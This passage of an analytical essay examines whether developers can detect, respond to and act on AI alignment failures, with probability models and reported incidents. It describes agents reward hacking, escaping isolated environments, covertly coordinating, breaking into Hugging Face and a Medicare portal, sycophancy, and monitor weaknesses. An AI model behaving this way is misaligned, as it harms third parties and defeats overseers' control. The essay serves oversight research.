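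Christiano also worries that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not much harder scientifically.

### Starting from a system that accepts correction

All of this assumes that developers can change a faulty system once they find the fault. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* defines corrigibility as a tendency for AI systems to let humans change their values. A system without it generally has a reason to interfere with testing and repair, since these threaten its goals. Both s and r are therefore likely to fall without corrigibility.

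Christiano has suggested that corrigibility might also improve itself. An AI system that only roughly shares its overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer would prefer a closer match, so it would help build a better successor. Developers would then only need to get close enough at the start. Researchers call the set of close-enough starting points a basin of attraction, because a system that starts anywhere in it would tend to become more corrigible.

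Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, asks whether a very careful team could make this work. He imagines an AI system equivalent to about a thousand brilliant people. Its developers control how many copies run and how fast, can read its reasoning, and set traps to catch misbehaviour. They have trained it on a vast number of examples of accepting correction, such as shutting down when told to and reporting any copy that suggests a plot. The examples contain mistakes, so the system is only roughly corrigible.

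Harms responds to each of Wentworth's mechanisms. He thinks watchful developers could notice a sudden jump in ability, unless it was very large. He expects the system to search its own mind for problems and report them, which would work against both deception and the hiding of problems. He is most worried that nobody knows exactly what corrigibility is, but he thinks it is simpler than human values and that a panel of sceptical philosophers could make progress on it with the system's help. His rough guesses are a 25% chance of disaster from a jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from conceptual confusion. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about an 11% chance of avoiding all three.

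He treats the three dangers as independent, but they may not be. A team that is good at avoiding one is probably better at avoiding the others, so with the same three guesses the chance of success could be as high as 30%. It could also be zero, because the guesses add up to more than 100% and at least one danger might occur in every case. Either way, Harms and Wentworth agree that the plan would probably fail, and Harms denies only that we can already know it would.

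In the example, Harms adds another way to notice hidden failures, since the system would report on itself. Wentworth commented on Harms's essay that training can't select for an honest search, because developers see only the output. They reward reports that sound like the result of an honest search, and such reports may be easier to fake than to produce honestly.

Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A pupil who gets a few equations right may only have learned a trick, but a teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles, and each good result is some evidence that the pupil understands. Wentworth answered that people who rely on indirect evidence like this usually aren't measuring what they think they are, and may not even update in the right direction. In the notation used here, he doubts that they know whether s is higher than f.

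The claim that the worst failures are also the hardest to notice seems too strong as a general rule, because auditing games that include sound models can check it, as Treutlein's did. But Wentworth's point is much harder to answer for a failure that nobody knows how to plant in a model.

### Testing a ship on a lake

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) expects iteration to fix all the detectable problems quickly and then "run out of fuel". He compares an AI developer to someone building a new kind of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. The tests will reveal leaks and poor handling, and fixing those is the easy part. To know that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, the builder needs a theory of waves, salt and rust.

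After an AI system has run ten large research projects, learned from them and helped to redesign itself, it may no longer endorse habits that kept it well behaved in testing. It can't necessarily warn its developers beforehand, because it would be guessing about its future self much as they are. Developers also tend to respond to bad behaviour by training against examples of it, which makes the behaviour go away whether or not they have fixed the cause.

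Suppose the developer in the example repairs every failure it notices, then runs the same tests again, with the same chance of noticing each remaining failure. The average sensitivity falls from 0.865 in the first round to 0.38 in the second and 0.12 in the third, because most of the remaining failures are hidden. Gillen accepts that every problem caught improves the odds a little, but he thinks the gains soon level off and that this approach is almost certain to fail. He also admits that an exercise in imagining hidden flaws can make the risk look too high, because people are rewarded for thinking of implausible ones.

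One reader replied that shipbuilders don't have to wait ten years. They can put bolts in warm seawater to rust them quickly, and then test the bolts' strength. AI developers might similarly put a model through a long series of research projects in a closed setting. Gillen doubts that this would help enough, because a model able to do such research could also recognise that it was being tested. Another reader asked why a corrigible system couldn't report a change in its aims as soon as the change began. Gillen answered that people who stop endorsing a habit usually do so all at once, though he agreed that some changes might be gradual enough to catch.

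Harms has since moved closer to the critics' view. He still thinks corrigibility is a promising aim. But after talking to Gillen and Wentworth, he expects that without a better theory of how AI minds work, developers will lose the ability to notice flaws long before a system is fully corrigible. He compares this to a mechanic who changes parts in a grinding engine until the noise stops, which doesn't prove the engine is sound. With an ordinary engine, the mechanic can find out by driving the car.

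### What would show who is right?

When failures come to light after a model has passed its tests, developers could check whether the tests covered failures of that kind. If they usually did, more or better testing of the same sort should help. If they usually didn't, that supports Wentworth and Gillen, and developers should put more effort into finding new kinds of test.

People on both sides of this question would need to record what each test covers before failures occur. For example, researchers had already been testing models for deliberate underperformance when GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research. But there was no evidence that Astra's underperformance was strategic, so either side could later cite the case as support for its view.

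The number of failures found in repeated rounds of testing is also informative. The table starts with a thousand failures and assumes that the developer repairs each one it finds.

| Round | Found if s = 0.865 for every failure | Found if s = 0.95 for 900 and 0.1 for 100 | Found if s = 0.95 for 900 and 0 for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 865 | 865 | 855 |
| 2 | 117 | 52 | 43 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 2 |
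| 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Left after round 4 | fewer than 1 | 66 | 100 |

After two rounds, the developer in the middle column has more reason to be pleased than the one in the first, because the number of failures it finds per round has fallen faster. If it assumed that every failure was equally easy to notice, it would estimate that about 3 remained, but 83 actually do. By the fourth round, the number it finds has almost stopped falling, which is a sign that some failures are much harder to notice than others.

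There is no such sign in the last column. The developer stops finding new failures, just as it would if the system were nearly sound, and will learn about the remaining hundred only from a different kind of test or from the harm they do.

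## Does the warning come early enough for the fallback to work?

A developer may notice a failure too late. While its staff find the fault and decide what to do, the system may do harm that no fallback can undo. The timeliness t measures how often the warning comes soon enough.

### A race against the harm

Start the clock when a faulty system first has the opportunity to do serious harm. Let D be the average time until somebody notices the fault, and H the average time until irreversible harm. Let R be the time between noticing the fault and the fallback taking effect. (The capital letters are lengths of time, unlike the probabilities d and r.)

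Suppose that D and H are averages of exponential waiting times, which means that the chance of the event on any given day doesn't depend on how long it has already been coming. Detection happens at a rate of 1/D per day and harm at a rate of 1/H, so detection comes first with probability

(1/D)/(1/D + 1/H) = H/(H + D).

The harm must then hold off for another R days while the developer responds. Because the waiting time has no memory, the chance of this is e^(−R/H), however long detection took. Multiplying the two gives

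t = e^(−R/H) × H/(H + D).

If detection takes 7 days on average and harm takes 30, detection comes before the harm with probability 30/37, or 0.81. But if the response then takes 10 days, t is only 0.58. Using 0.58 instead of 0.8 for t in the running example raises the whole plan's risk from 0.119 to 0.141.

Shortening the response by a day raises t to 0.601, and shortening the average detection time by a day raises it to 0.597. Shortening the response helps slightly more because detection often takes much less time than average, while the response always takes the full ten days.

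The value of t depends heavily on the exponential assumption. If the harm always took exactly 30 days, the developer would have 20 days to notice the fault, and t would be 0.94. If it always took exactly 9 days, a ten-day response would always be too late and t would be 0, whereas the exponential formula gives 0.19. The formula also assumes that detection and harm are independent, but when the harm itself reveals the fault, the warning always comes too late.

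Using an average H can also make t look too high. If half of all failures cause harm after 3 days on average and half after 57, the average is still 30 days, but t is 0.38 instead of 0.58. The fallback almost always comes too late for the fast failures, and the extra time in the slow ones doesn't make up for this.

### When harm comes sooner

Only the ratios between the three times matter. If H falls to a tenth of its former value, the developer has to notice and respond ten times faster to keep the same t.

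| Average time to harm (H) | t if D = 7 days, R = 10 days | t if D = 7 days, R = 1 day | t if D = 1 day, R = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 30 days | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 10 days | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 3 days | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 1 day | below 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Faster AI progress would probably shorten H, since a more capable model can do more damage in a day. Giving agents more autonomy would shorten it too. An agent that needs a person's approval for each important step can do harm only as fast as people approve its requests, and this limit disappears when the developer lets it act alone.

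The number of copies also matters. If one copy of a faulty model takes 30 days on average to cause serious harm, ten independent copies will cause the first such harm after 3 days on average. They also give the developer ten times as many chances to notice the fault, so D might fall from 7 days to 0.7. But the response still takes 10 days, so t falls from 0.58 to 0.03.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its exploitation. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Australian government has told its agencies that AI is reducing attack timelines from days to hours. These warnings are about cyberattacks in general, but a misaligned agent with the same skills could presumably work just as fast.

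AI can shorten D and R as well, for instance by reading logs that no person has time to read. It is less likely to speed up a response that depends on executives meeting, checking the facts and agreeing to withdraw a product.

### A rollback that took five days

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

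According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days and the full response about two.

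This was an easy case because the fault showed up in ordinary conversation, so user feedback could reveal it, and because OpenAI had the previous version ready and controlled which version people used. Even so, the rollback couldn't undo anything users had done on the model's advice, and OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of fault can raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

OpenAI could have avoided even those five days. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

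### A breach that took months to report

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

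| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, see the email | 84 |
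| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |

Most of the delay was in detection. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Australia's systems hadn't detected the intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

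Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributes the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking reduces false alarms, but if H is 30 days, a 29-day check multiplies t by 0.38. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A mistaken rollback disrupts every user, while a mistaken warning to a website's owner wastes a few hours of their time. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, seemed to accept this in October, when he told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

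If serious harm took an average of 30 days to follow each failure, the chance of avoiding it would be 85% over GPT-4o's five days and 5% over the 88 days of the Medicare case.

The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". The warning came far too late to prevent anything the agent might have done in June, so the damage was limited by what the agent did and what the portal contained.

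The breach also weakens an assumption behind the retraining loop, that a warning before release always comes in time. This model was still in internal testing when it entered another organisation's computer. Tests before release are early enough only if the model can't do serious harm during them.

In November, Australia accepted a review's recommendation that AI companies be required to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. Such a rule could remove most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. It wouldn't directly shorten the 54 days before the discovery, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

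### What must still be true when the warning comes

A fallback can become useless before the system does any harm. If someone copies a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run the model), the developer can no longer withdraw every copy. H should therefore measure the time until serious harm or the loss of the fallback, whichever comes first. If harm takes 30 days on average and losing control of the weights takes 60, the earlier of the two happens after 20 days on average. With D = 7 and R = 10, t falls from 0.58 to 0.45.

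Rolling back to a sound version is difficult if the fault went unnoticed for a long time, because later versions may have inherited it. A company that updates its model every month and takes 54 days to notice a fault may find it in the previous version too. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) suggest that a developer withdraw several versions when it is unclear whether going back one would solve the problem. Even the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was in some doubt, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in that model for some time.

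The developer must also still control the weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their plan because restrictions on those are largely unenforceable. Rolling back a model changes only its future behavior, so it can't retrieve files that an agent has already sent to someone else or take back weapon-building instructions that a user has already read.

If **retraining** took 60 days, about as long as OpenAI needed to replace GPT-6.1 Astra, and the faulty model stayed in use throughout, t would be only 0.11 with D = 7 and H = 30.

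It also needs a training process that isn't causing the fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind that incident. In one case, an agent tasked with recreating a program exploited a security weakness to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for succeeding. More training with the same scoring could make this behaviour worse. One probable cause of the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so repeating the training without changing the rewards might well have produced another sycophantic model.

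**Pausing** can be the fastest of the four, but it prevents further harm only from systems the developer can still stop. Other companies may hold copies of the weights, and an agent may have started programs on computers its developer doesn't control. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on procedures in advance with partner companies and computing providers.

A pause also gives slower fallbacks time to work. If the developer can stop the system within a few hours of noticing the fault and keep it off until the new one is ready, t rises from 0.11 to about 0.81, even if retraining takes two months. OpenAI handled GPT-4o this way on a small scale, quickly changing the model's instructions while it prepared the full rollback.

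**Switching method** requires a reserve method that already works on the kind of system that has failed. If a developer needed POST training for a leading model today, it might first have to do years of research. R would then include that research as well as a new training run. If two years of work remained, t would be close to zero unless H were also measured in years.

### Preparing a fast response

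In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues wrote one of the early plans for correcting AI models after release. They borrowed from computer security, where organisations prepare for intrusions by deciding in advance who will do what. They observed that little public work had addressed how a developer should respond when a released model misbehaves.

They describe a range of corrections, because a developer whose only option is a full shutdown may hesitate to act. The developer can block particular users, limit how many requests the model answers, remove abilities such as web browsing, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. Narrower measures harm customers less, so a developer can take them sooner and on weaker evidence.

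Their preparations mostly reduce R. The developer writes down which events will trigger a response, decides who has the authority to act, and trains staff to carry out the plan. In one of their examples, the trigger is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, moves most users to the previous generation of the model, and keeps the current one available only to customers whose safety depends on it.

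For some harms, even a prepared meeting is too slow. Once a user has received instructions for making a pathogen, the developer can't take them back, so O'Brien and colleagues want a filter to block such instructions automatically. An automatic response brings R close to zero, but only for failures that someone has anticipated. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also want people to be able to intervene when no preset limit has been crossed. Their example is Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

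Preparation becomes more important as people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Suddenly withdrawing a model that emergency services or power companies use could lead to deaths. Unless those customers already have a backup, the developer may have to wait while they find one. R can therefore grow as AI spreads through the economy, and greater autonomy shortens H.

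The plan's focus on paying customers is dated. The agent in the Medicare case had no paying customers, so blocking users or limiting their requests wouldn't have stopped it. Restricting the tools it could use might have, but OpenAI would have had to apply those restrictions to its own internal tests.

### Errors that can wait and errors that can't

A late warning matters much less for low-stakes errors, which do little harm individually. Suppose a model's slightly bad advice would do one unit of harm a day for a year. If the developer corrects the model after 17 days, the average delay in the earlier example, this prevents 348 of the 365 units, or about 95%. The developer doesn't need to prevent the first mistake, and each mistake it finds can help it train a better model.

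High-stakes errors don't allow this, because a single one may do most of the possible harm. With the same average delay of 17 days and H = 30, the developer has a 58% chance of acting in time, and if the developer is late, the fallback prevents little or none of the harm. This is a good argument for letting developers learn from mistakes in products like a writing assistant, while requiring much stronger evidence before they let an AI system run a power grid.

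The harm from low-stakes errors grows the longer they go unnoticed, so a slight bias in a model that millions of people consult could do great damage over several years. As with leaded petrol, each individual effect might be too small to attract attention.

It can also be hard to tell which errors are low-stakes. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the same persistence in getting round a refusal could have been disastrous in a hospital's control system. Developers should judge an error by the worst that the same behaviour could plausibly do elsewhere. A minor incident can then be a valuable early warning, because it may reveal a dangerous habit before it causes serious harm.

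Developers and their customers also have some control over the stakes, since they choose where to use a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in some areas, such as nuclear launch decisions, relying on a fallback may be riskier than limiting the AI system's role from the start.

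## Does a warning lead anyone to act?

The review that uncovered the Medicare breach followed a more serious attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That attack is the best-documented evidence so far on the action probability a, the chance that those in charge start a fallback after a timely warning. OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, but the agents kept running.

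### Three warnings before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except for the training run of 11 June, which comes from an OpenAI talk cited in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

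| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent in training using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training continued, and on 11 June a new model started training with access to the same internal service |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
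| 5 July | After an outage the night before, signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to the same service | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Three warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in, so OpenAI had time to respond to each.

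OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials they had found in their own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, which is how OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible.

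OpenAI had earlier warnings, according to its report. One team saw agents using a message board in May, and responders connected one to the network activity in June. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or didn't grasp what it meant. This counts against a and not against s, because somebody had noticed. The report differs from thezvi's August account in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, which said OpenAI had detected the message board only after the attack.

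The decision on 27 June to continue the test is the clearest failure to act, because the responders had already worked out correctly what the agents were doing. It probably looked more reasonable at the time, because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, and network scanning may have seemed like part of the exercise.

On 5 July OpenAI acted quickly, but it treated the problem as a weakness in the software. It fixed the weakness, reported it to the software's maker, and went back to testing the agents. This left a likely cause of their behaviour in place, because agents with no honest way to complete a task still had a strong reason to look for a dishonest one. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI later found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

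OpenAI now accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". METR's investigators did not examine how OpenAI responded, so OpenAI is the only source for who knew what.

### How sure should a developer be before it acts?

A developer rarely knows that a system has failed. It has a warning, which may be false, and it has to choose between two possible mistakes. Let C1 be the cost of acting when the system is sound, and C2 the cost of not acting when it has failed. Let x be the probability that the system has failed, given everything the developer knows. Then

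expected cost of acting = (1 − x) × C1,

expected cost of not acting = x × C2.

Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which means when

x > C1/(C1 + C2).

If a needless stop causes a loss of 1 (C1) and a missed failure causes a loss of 50 (C2), the threshold for stopping is 1/51, or about 2%. The developer should therefore sometimes stop a system that is very probably fine. Suppose the developer receives a hundred warnings, each with a 3% chance of being right. Acting on all of them would lead to about 97 needless stops and a total loss of 97, while ignoring them all would lead to about three failures and a total loss of 150.

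C2 should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If acting would prevent only half the harm, because the warning comes too late or the fallback is too weak, C2 falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 3.8%.

C1 depends on how the developer responds. If it can pause a system for an hour at a loss of 0.01 while someone investigates, and this protects against the same harm, the threshold is only 0.02%. OpenAI could have stopped a single test on 27 June, which would also have lost little. Even if the staff had put the chance of serious harm at 5%, stopping would have been right as long as the harm was more than 19 times as bad as losing the test results. It very likely was, since OpenAI later had to shut down a whole family of research models.

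### Small warnings in different hands

The people who saw the warnings in May, June and July may each have had too little evidence to justify stopping anything. Suppose that there is at first a 0.5% chance that something is seriously wrong, and that each of three warnings is three times as likely if it is. If the warnings are otherwise independent, the probability rises like this:

- no warnings: 0.5%
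- one warning: 1.5%
- two warnings: 4.3%
- three warnings: 11.9%

With a threshold of 2%, someone who has seen only one of the three warnings should carry on, but someone who has seen all three should certainly stop. If three teams have one warning each, they can all follow the rule correctly and nobody will act. A company can therefore raise *a* without changing anyone's judgement by making sure one person or team sees every warning. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response and decide in advance which teams must take part and who can order a pause.

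### False alarms

People on call also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose one agent run in a thousand goes seriously wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the sound ones. In 100,000 runs it will flag 90 bad runs and 999 sound ones, so about 8% of its alerts will be real. This is well above 2%, so the staff should stop the run at every alert. But they will see about eleven false alarms for each real one, and after a few weeks it would be natural to assume that the next alert is false too.

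Staff would sometimes be right to ignore an alert. If the monitor flagged 10% of sound runs, only 0.9% of alerts would be correct, which is below the threshold. Staff would then need a second, cheaper check before stopping anything expensive. A high false alarm rate f therefore lowers a both by making people careless and by giving them a good reason not to act.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule for its most serious alerts. If the staff on call can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is fairly close to what the formula recommends, because a 2% threshold allows a run to continue only if the staff are at least 98% sure that nothing is wrong. The deadline also limits how long the agents can keep working during an investigation.

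The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, though. The staff knew the alert was real but didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI is trying to address this with a list of behaviours that staff must always escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

### Why companies wait for stronger evidence

A company that applies the rule correctly may still act too late for everyone else, because it uses its own losses. Suppose, as before, that society loses 1 from a pause and 50 from a failure. If the pause also lets rivals take customers, the company may lose 3 from it. If most of the harm from a failure would fall on other people, the company may lose only 5 from a failure. Its threshold is then 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%, about 19 times the threshold based on society's losses.

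Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom" on safety. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which faces the same incentives. The company's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November and then fell to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei told shareholders and the public about "costly delays" to the company's models.

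Legal liability, by contrast, gives a company more reason to act on a warning. If the company in the example expected to pay for half the harm instead of a tenth, its threshold for acting would fall from 37.5% to 10.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* mentions that 15 American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident, and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena.

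Money already spent can also distort the decision. Stopping a training run doesn't recover the 10 units already spent on it, so they don't belong in C1. If the developer counts them anyway, the threshold rises from 2% to 11/61, or 18%. The model's future value does belong in C1, and executives who have just finished an expensive model may find it hard to separate that value from the money they spent.

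### Evidence that only insiders believe

The people who find a problem often can't stop the system themselves, so they have to persuade someone who can. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that persuading that person will be very hard if the only evidence comes from inside the model.

Suppose researchers train a tool to read a model's internal activity, and the tool indicates that an action would have terrible consequences that the model intends. People examine the action and listen to an explanation, but still can't see what is wrong with it. Redwood doubts that the warning would lead a company to do anything drastic, even if the tool had strong scientific support. It thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and that even this may not be enough.

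The researchers and the executives could both be reasoning well. If the researchers trust the tool and put x at 30%, while the executives don't trust it and put x at 1%, they will reach opposite decisions even if both use the same 2% threshold.

One way around this is to use the tool to find a situation in which the model does something obviously bad, and show people that behavior. The search has to be fair, because with enough effort it may be possible to make almost any model look misaligned. Researchers who trust the tool can also take easier precautions in their own work without having to persuade anyone else. One reader of Redwood's essay saw it as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their results better, which would presumably help in some cases.

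The problem is likely to get worse as models improve. Redwood points out that a sufficiently capable model could take harmful actions too subtle for anyone to explain, even with help from other AI systems. So *a* may be lowest for some of the hidden failures that already have a low *s*.

The evidence before the Hugging Face attack was behavioural, and some of it was easy to understand. Agents that were supposed to be offline had reached the internet, yet nobody stopped them.

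### Deciding in advance

A developer can avoid some of these arguments by setting its trigger before it has spent the money, before a release date is close, and before anyone's favourite model is under suspicion. Agreement is also easier to reach at that stage. Redwood suggests that people who are worried about misalignment and people who aren't could make a kind of bet by signing a binding contract that takes effect if a certain test finds misalignment. The sceptics expect the test to find nothing, so they would expect to give up little by signing.

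Commitments of this general kind have been common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common element of AI companies' policies. The usual condition is that a model develops a dangerous capability before the company has adequate protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI can't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

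These triggers depend on a model's capabilities, so they can miss alignment failures, which concern how it tends to behave. A weak model can break rules constantly without ever reaching a capability threshold. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of the safety group that oversees the framework, so someone still has to decide whether to act when a trigger is met. OpenAI has since promised to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training as well, with more serious misbehaviour leading to immediate containment.

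A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Amodei later made the main argument against such a pause. In a passage quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

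This argument has some force. If a rival would cause 80% of the same harm anyway, pausing prevents only a fifth of it, so C2 falls from 50 to 10 and the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. But competition is also the main reason to make a pledge, since a company with no rivals could pause whenever it liked. A pledge that a company abandons when pausing becomes expensive adds little to a.

Amodei says that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". That is better than nothing, but the statement doesn't specify what evidence would convince the company, and the people judging the evidence would be those with the most to lose from stopping.

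According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei argues that regulators should be able to block training as well as releases. He says self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Existing law has a large gap for unreleased models. The Next Web notes that the European Union's duties to report serious incidents apply only once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that was never put on the market.

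### The pauses of 2026

After the attack, OpenAI became much more willing to halt work on its models. By 23 July it had stopped nearly all work with the family of research models involved, and two days later it ended training and use of the main one. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety.

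The next pause followed a much smaller incident on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a model in training limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a monitor caught it. OpenAI paused its frontier training and had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found ways to escape from isolated machines and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) adds that models now train without live internet access.

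Outsiders can't be sure how well the repairs work. In October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

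On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI acted on its own tests before release, at a commercial cost.

The companies have been cautious in some ways since then, but they haven't stopped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says each model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which makes such decisions much easier to carry out.

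Anthropic delayed early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. He presented the company's measures as experiments and did not promise to keep them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi is unconvinced by the broader strategy. He thinks Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too, and that its safety standards are far too low.

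Employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) says the options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and halting training of more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt.

### Do warnings work, or only harm?

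These events support two readings. The hopeful one is that warnings now lead to action. The best evidence is how OpenAI responded to two similar incidents, in May and September, when its staff saw that an AI agent in training had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI continued training in May but paused it in September, although nobody had reported serious harm from the September incident. Anthropic's delay and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also came without a disaster involving the models concerned.

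On the other reading, the companies acted only because harm had already happened. All the pauses came after the Hugging Face break-in, and after a summer in which Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. Even the quick response on 19 July followed signs of serious damage inside OpenAI's own systems, though staff didn't yet know these were linked to Hugging Face.

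The attack may have made OpenAI more likely to act on warnings, but the comparison rests on only six warnings. None of the three before the attack led OpenAI to stop the agents for more than two days. The three clearest warnings after it, on 19 July, on 20 September and in the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, all led OpenAI to stop or hold back a model. If the attack had made no difference, a split this complete in this direction would happen by chance one time in twenty.

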